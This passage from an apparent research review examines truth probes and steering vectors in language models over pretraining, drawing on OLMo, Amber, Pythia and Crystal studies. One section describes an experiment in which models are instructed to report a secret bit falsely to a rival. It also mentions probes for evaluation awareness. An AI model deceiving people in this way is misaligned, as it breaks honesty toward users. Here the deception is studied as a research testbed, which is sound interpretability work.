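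The order of the names can matter too. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 2 models questions such as "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Raul Maradona?" and then swapped the names, so that both versions asked about the same fact. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter chat model accepted the fact. Common names appeared at least 100,000 times in Dolma, Ai2's public training dataset, and rare ones fewer than 1,000 times.

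| Relation | Common name first | Rare name first | Both names common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses | 71% | 45% | about 67% |
| Siblings | 79% | 68% | about 78% |
| Twin towns | 18% | 11% | about 23% |
| Shared borders | 15% | 14% | about 67% |

The order of the names made no significant difference when both were common, or for statements about borders even when one name was rare. He et al. suggest that famous people and places usually come first in a sentence, so the model gets more training on that order. But the comparison used only true statements, so the model may instead be more likely to answer "yes" when a question opens with a famous name, which wouldn't help it tell true statements from false ones. Testing false statements in both orders would show which explanation is right.

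Wording has a measurable effect on truth probes themselves. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, a 2025 study from Meta's FAIR laboratory, altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, or translating them. To estimate how unusual each version was, the researchers used perplexity. For a text of N tokens, this is

exp[ −(1/N) Σ log p(token given the tokens before it) ].

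A perplexity of 20 means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. For OLMo models, perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's phrases appeared in Dolma, and using those phrase counts instead led to the same conclusions.

On plain statements, linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUC of at least 0.96, but the AUC fell as the wording became more unusual. Each altered version had its own probe, trained and tested on that version, so training only on normal wording can't explain the drop. Nonlinear probes and prompted judgements also got worse, and the decline persisted on questions the model could answer correctly.

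Resemblance to the training text can't be the whole explanation, because translation into French or Spanish lowered the AUC considerably without raising perplexity, and topics with more familiar wording weren't more robust. Typos may also stop a model from recognising a name, which doesn't mean it fails to represent whether the statement is true. Still, the results suggest that counting facts alone isn't enough. If early checkpoints are at least as sensitive to wording as these finished models, a truth study could find a later onset simply because it used less common phrasing.

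### A frequency test with public data

Researchers could now test directly whether the separation of true from false statements depends on how often the model has seen each fact or on its total training. The revised OLMo-7B is a good candidate because its checkpoints are closely spaced and the counting tool that Merullo and colleagues released works on its training batches. At each checkpoint, researchers would count how often each fact's subject and answer had appeared together so far. They would then group the facts by that count, using ranges such as 0, 1 to 9, 10 to 99, and 100 to 999, and measure the probe's AUC for each group.

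One plot would show AUC against the count, with a separate curve for each checkpoint. Another would show AUC against total tokens, with a separate curve for each range of counts.

| Commoner facts at the same checkpoint | Same count at a later checkpoint | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Higher AUC | Same AUC | Exposure to each fact sets the timing |
| Same AUC | Higher AUC | General training sets the timing |
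| Higher AUC | Higher AUC | Both exposure and general training matter |
| Higher AUC | Lower AUC | The model forgets facts between widely spaced appearances |

If exposure sets the timing, the curves for different checkpoints will coincide. The overall onset would depend mainly on how common the test facts are, so two studies could correctly report different onsets for the same model. If general training sets the timing, common and rare facts will start to separate together, which could reflect a shared truth mechanism or just better representations of sentences. A plateau would produce a mixed result, in which no group separates at first and then all the facts with enough exposures separate at about the same time.

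Facts that have never appeared in the training data are a useful control. If the probe separates true from false statements about them, it must be relying on something other than memory of the fact, such as a surname that suggests a nationality.

The test should also count how often the names in each false statement appear together in the training data. True pairs usually appear together more often than random false ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting which names often appear together. The test should therefore include false statements such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", whose names are often paired. If the AUC rises with frequency only when the false pairs are rare, the probe is probably detecting association rather than truth.

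The probe's training data should also contain the same mixture of common and rare facts at every checkpoint. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) retrained truth probes after relabelling some statements about invented things as true. This generally caused the probes to misclassify more factually true statements when the relabelled statements used newly made-up names than when they used familiar fictional names, such as Bikini Bottom. The familiarity of the training statements can therefore shift a probe's boundary between true and untrue.

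Plotting recall for the same facts would be useful, because recall may depend on frequency differently. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models could complete a fact in its original Wikipedia passage and whether they could answer questions about it. The models did better on popular facts by only a few percentage points when completing passages, but often by more than 25 points when answering questions. Davidson and colleagues likewise conclude that verification needs less exposure than recall. If AUC rises at lower counts than recall does, the activations contain usable information about a fact before the model can produce it.

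Even with better counting, the facts that have appeared 1,000 times in the public data differ between early and late checkpoints. A fact with 1,000 appearances after 100 billion tokens will probably have about 10,000 after a trillion, so the facts with 1,000 at the later checkpoint are much more obscure. A lower AUC there might therefore reflect harder facts instead of forgetting. Comparing facts from the same relation, with names of similar length, would reduce the problem. To remove it, researchers could insert the same invented facts into training from several checkpoints, as Chang and colleagues did, and run a truth probe after each exposure.

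## Is the direction found early in training the one the finished model uses?

No published study seems to have followed a truth direction through pretraining to see whether it stays the same. The closest evidence is a steering experiment in which a truth direction from halfway through Amber's training worked about as well in the finished chat model as the chat model's own direction. Directions for other concepts keep changing for much of pretraining. The direction a probe finds when true and false statements first become separable is therefore probably not the one the finished model uses, though the two may overlap.

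### Comparing directions at two checkpoints

The simplest test is the cosine similarity between the directions at two checkpoints,

cos(v₁, v₂) = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖).

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a 7-billion-parameter model, usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. Directions for unrelated concepts can have a higher cosine, because activations vary much more along some directions than others.

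The result also depends on how researchers obtain the direction. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weight vectors of 150 probes, across 25 tasks and two models, with the direction along which the classes differed. The median cosine between the two was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The weight vectors also varied more than that direction when the training questions changed. The difference of means is therefore a safer choice, because a low cosine between two separately trained probes could partly result from how they were fitted.

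A direction can change a lot without any loss of probe performance. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained further with reinforcement learning. Probes separated reasoning problems from factual questions with an AUC of 1.00 in both models. But the average cosine between the two models' directions was only 0.45, both for the difference of means and for probe weights. The activations had changed by a similar amount, since the two models' last-layer activations for the same prompt had an average cosine of 0.49. A classifier that saw only the words also reached an AUC of 0.99, so the probes may have been detecting vocabulary.

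The old direction can still separate true from false statements when its cosine with the new one is only 0.45. Suppose true and false statements once differed along (1, 0) and now differ by (1, 2). The cosine between these directions is 1/√5, or about 0.45, but the two groups' centres are still 1 apart along the old direction. If statements within each group vary by only about 0.2 along it, the old probe still separates them almost perfectly.

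### When the whole activation space moves

Training can change a model's entire encoding at once, including how it encodes truth. In the example from the first section, the truth direction was (3, −1). Suppose further training rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Suppose later layers also adjust to keep the model's predictions the same. The truth direction, computed as the difference of means, is now (1, 3).

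| Label | Old activation | New activation | Old direction's score on it | New direction's score on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) | −7 | 11 |
| true | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) | −9 | 7 |
| true | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | −8 | 4 |
| false | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) | −12 | 6 |
| false | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −4 | 2 |
| false | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | −6 | −2 |

The new direction gives exactly the scores the old one gave before the rotation, because the truth representation has only rotated along with everything else. All three tests would still suggest that it had changed. The old direction, applied as a frozen probe, now has an AUC of 0.33, and its cosine with the new direction is 0. Steering with the old vector would fail because it no longer points from false to true.

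We learn more when an old direction works in a later model than when it fails. If it works, the space can't have rotated very far, at least along that direction.

Researchers could test whether the truth direction changed on its own or rotated with the rest of the activation space. They would run ordinary sentences through both checkpoints, find the rotation that best maps the early activations onto the later ones, and apply it to the early truth direction. If the rotated direction separates true from false statements in the later model, the truth direction probably rotated with the rest of the space.

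### How harmfulness directions change in Olmo 3

Maruyama and Pace's study of harmful prompts provides the most detailed record of directions over pretraining. Neighbouring checkpoints had similar directions, and checkpoints further apart had less similar ones. The directions fell into three groups: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. Uneven checkpoint spacing may exaggerate the boundary within pretraining, but the boundary at post-training was clearer.

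The probe direction for evaluation awareness also changes between the base model and its post-trained versions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that directions from three post-training stages of Olmo models had cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model. A direction found early in pretraining could therefore match the finished base model better than the chat model built from it.

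The early growth and shrinking of the harmfulness directions ended between steps 100,000 and 200,000, after roughly 420 to 840 billion tokens. After that, the directions mostly changed in angle. The variance within the harmful and harmless groups of prompts fell by orders of magnitude, so the shrinking doesn't mean that the two groups became harder to separate.

The average activation for harmless prompts shifted at the same checkpoints as the averages for all seven kinds of harm. The angle between each kind of harm and harm in general changed sharply in the first few checkpoints and then barely changed, even though the directions themselves kept turning. A rotation of the whole space would produce this pattern. However, some of the stability comes from the method, because every direction is measured from the same harmless average and the general direction combines all seven kinds.

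Maruyama and Pace also applied directions from several checkpoints unchanged to all the others. Those from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but did much worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 (roughly 340 billion tokens) onwards worked both later in pretraining and after post-training. But many of the labels in this test could be guessed from surface wording, and even the direction from the untrained model scored well on later checkpoints. A direction may therefore transfer because it detects the same words. They did not run this test for truth, where they measured only a new direction at each checkpoint.

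### What a frozen truth probe can show

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) directly compares frozen and fresh truth probes, though in finished models. Jayabahu gave models a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. One experiment used the same Llama-3.1-8B weights and varied only the wording of the instructions. Fresh probes, trained on ally conversations for each of 14 wordings, had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations. A single frozen probe, trained with a fifteenth wording, had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000 across all 14.

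With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on ally conversations could detect either one. With a rival, they are opposites, so a probe that detects the required answer ranks the bits backwards. For one wording, the fresh and frozen probes both classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the fresh probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

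If new probes trained at successive checkpoints switched cues like this, their scores on other statements could jump even if the model's truth representation had barely changed.

Frozen probes can also mislead. Jayabahu trained one on prompts that stated a binary value and tested it on prompts where the model had to infer the value by comparing two numbers. In one Gemma-2-9B model, the frozen probe's AUC fell as low as 0.282, while a probe trained on the new prompts reached 1.000 by layer 24. A failed transfer shows the old direction no longer ranks the cases correctly, but the information may still be present in another direction.

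Control statements can help explain why a probe fails. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, researchers trained truth probes on chat models, fine-tuned the models on documents containing invented claims, and applied the probes unchanged. Directly fine-tuning the Qwen3-14B chat model lowered the probe's AUC from 0.84 to 0.65 for separating real people, places and things from fictional and made-up ones. On control statements about unrelated facts, such as translations and city locations, the AUC fell only from 1.00 to about 0.98, or from about 0.97 to 0.89 inside chat prompts.

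General drift therefore probably explains only part of the larger drop. The rest is consistent with the fine-tuned models' answers, which also became much more likely to describe fictional things as real. A pretraining study could use the same kind of control, although fine-tuning is far shorter than pretraining and may move the activations much less.

### Matching features with crosscoders

A crosscoder can follow a feature even if its direction changes. It is a small network that describes the activations of several checkpoints using one shared list of features. For a piece of text with activation x_c at checkpoint c, it computes

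f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b) and x̂_c = D_c f + b_c.

Here f holds the strength of each feature, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and x̂_c is the crosscoder's reconstruction of x_c. The crosscoder's training loss penalises reconstruction error and active features, so only a few features are active on any token. Each checkpoint has its own E_c and D_c, so the same feature can have different directions early and late in pretraining.

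Training a separate list of features at each checkpoint would make this question harder to answer. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that such lists are hard to match because even a different random seed produces partly different features.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. They studied subject–verb agreement in grammar. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct word at each checkpoint, and then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

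share_c = |effect_c| / (sum of |effect| over all checkpoints).

The table gives three examples from Pythia-1B.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Pythia's accuracy on these tasks passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable, but the features behind it kept changing. Many early features detected particular words or word pieces, while later ones more often detected grammatical categories. OLMo-1B showed a similar shift over a longer period. In BLOOM, the most important features overlapped more across languages at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar.

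If truth behaves like grammar, one set of features could replace another while the AUC curve stays flat. A crosscoder could detect this, but only if it learns features related to truth, and truth may be spread across many of them. People label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, so the labels are partly subjective. Bayazit and colleagues also estimate the features' effects from gradients, which don't guarantee that a feature causes the behaviour.

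### A halfway vector in a finished model

Steering tests whether a direction affects a model's output. As in the LLaMA-2 experiments, a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much steering with its direction changes the output. In one of Jayabahu's Gemma models, when the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to a rival ranged from 37% to 52% as the more accurate truth direction was added at various strengths, and from 16% to 93% with the less accurate direction, which came from the ally-only probe.

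Qian and colleagues computed a steering vector from the Amber checkpoint halfway through pretraining, after about 630 billion tokens, by taking the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect TruthfulQA answers. They added this vector to the activations of AmberChat, the fine-tuned chat version of Amber, at every step of generating an answer, and compared the vector with one computed from AmberChat itself.

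| Measure | No steering | Halfway vector | AmberChat's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 39.3% | 73.2% | 69.8% |
| Informative answers on TruthfulQA | 94.8% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| ARC (school science) | 60.1% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 36.6% | 33.6% | 33.9% |
| MathQA (maths problems) | 25.9% | 24.2% | 24.8% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 39.0% | 38.8% | 39.4% |

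The halfway vector still worked after another 630 billion tokens of pretraining and then fine-tuning, which is good evidence that the activation space hadn't rotated far enough to make it useless. Its small advantage over AmberChat's own vector probably means little, because sampling error with about 400 test questions would be roughly 2 percentage points on each figure, and Qian and colleagues chose the layer and steering strength by searching for settings that worked well.

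That search also makes it harder to tell how similar the two directions are, and the paper doesn't report the cosine between them. A vector that points only partly along the useful direction can have the same effect if it is longer. For example, a vector with a cosine of 0.7 to that direction must be about 1.4 times as long to move the activations equally far along it, but it also moves them about as far at right angles to it.

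Halfway through training is also not early. Amber's probe accuracy had levelled off long before then, and in Pythia the truth signal appeared within about 10 billion tokens. Qian and colleagues also sampled vectors from other stages, and those from checkpoints with higher probe accuracy tended to steer better. This suggests that vectors from the very start of training work less well, but it doesn't show when they become useful.

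TruthfulQA rewards avoiding common misconceptions, so the vector may only make the model more sceptical of the questions, without making it better at telling true from false in general. The slight fall on MMLU fits this explanation. The vector did more than make AmberChat evasive, since 93% of its answers were still informative. A halfway vector computed from data on stereotypes lowered the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 37% to 29%, so not just any vector would have helped. A test on plain facts, such as the locations of cities, would show whether the effect extends beyond misconceptions.

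### When models begin to respond to steering

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) investigated when a model starts to respond to its own directions. The researchers used checkpoints of Crystal, a 7-billion-parameter LLM360 model, and briefly fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. They then took the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired prompts and added it to the last ten layers.

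Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust took longer to work and had a weaker effect. When prompted, the model could express anger before steering could produce it. The cosine similarity between anger directions at different checkpoints dropped suddenly near the point where steering began to work, so the earlier direction was probably not the one that later worked.

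For questions about science, common sense and reading passages, She and colleagues used the difference between correct and incorrect answers as the direction. Adding this direction lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later. On the ARC science questions, accuracy rose only at the final checkpoint. The researchers caution that the direction may not represent truthfulness itself.

The late onset may partly depend on the steering strength, which was the same at every checkpoint. In Olmo 3, average activations shrank after an early peak. If the same happened in Crystal, the steering would have been stronger relative to the activations later in training. Maruyama and Pace also tried scaling their harmfulness vectors to the size of the activations, but the earliest vectors still didn't reliably change how often the finished Olmo 3 chat model refused requests. Vectors from about step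 100,000 had modest effects, and those from post-training had much larger ones.

The late onset in Crystal doesn't contradict the Amber result, because Qian and colleagues tested their halfway vector only in AmberChat, the finished chat model. A model might separate correct from incorrect answers before its later layers make much use of the difference. In that case, the vector would work in AmberChat but have little effect at the checkpoint it came from. To test this, researchers could give that checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning that She and colleagues used, then steer it with its own vector.
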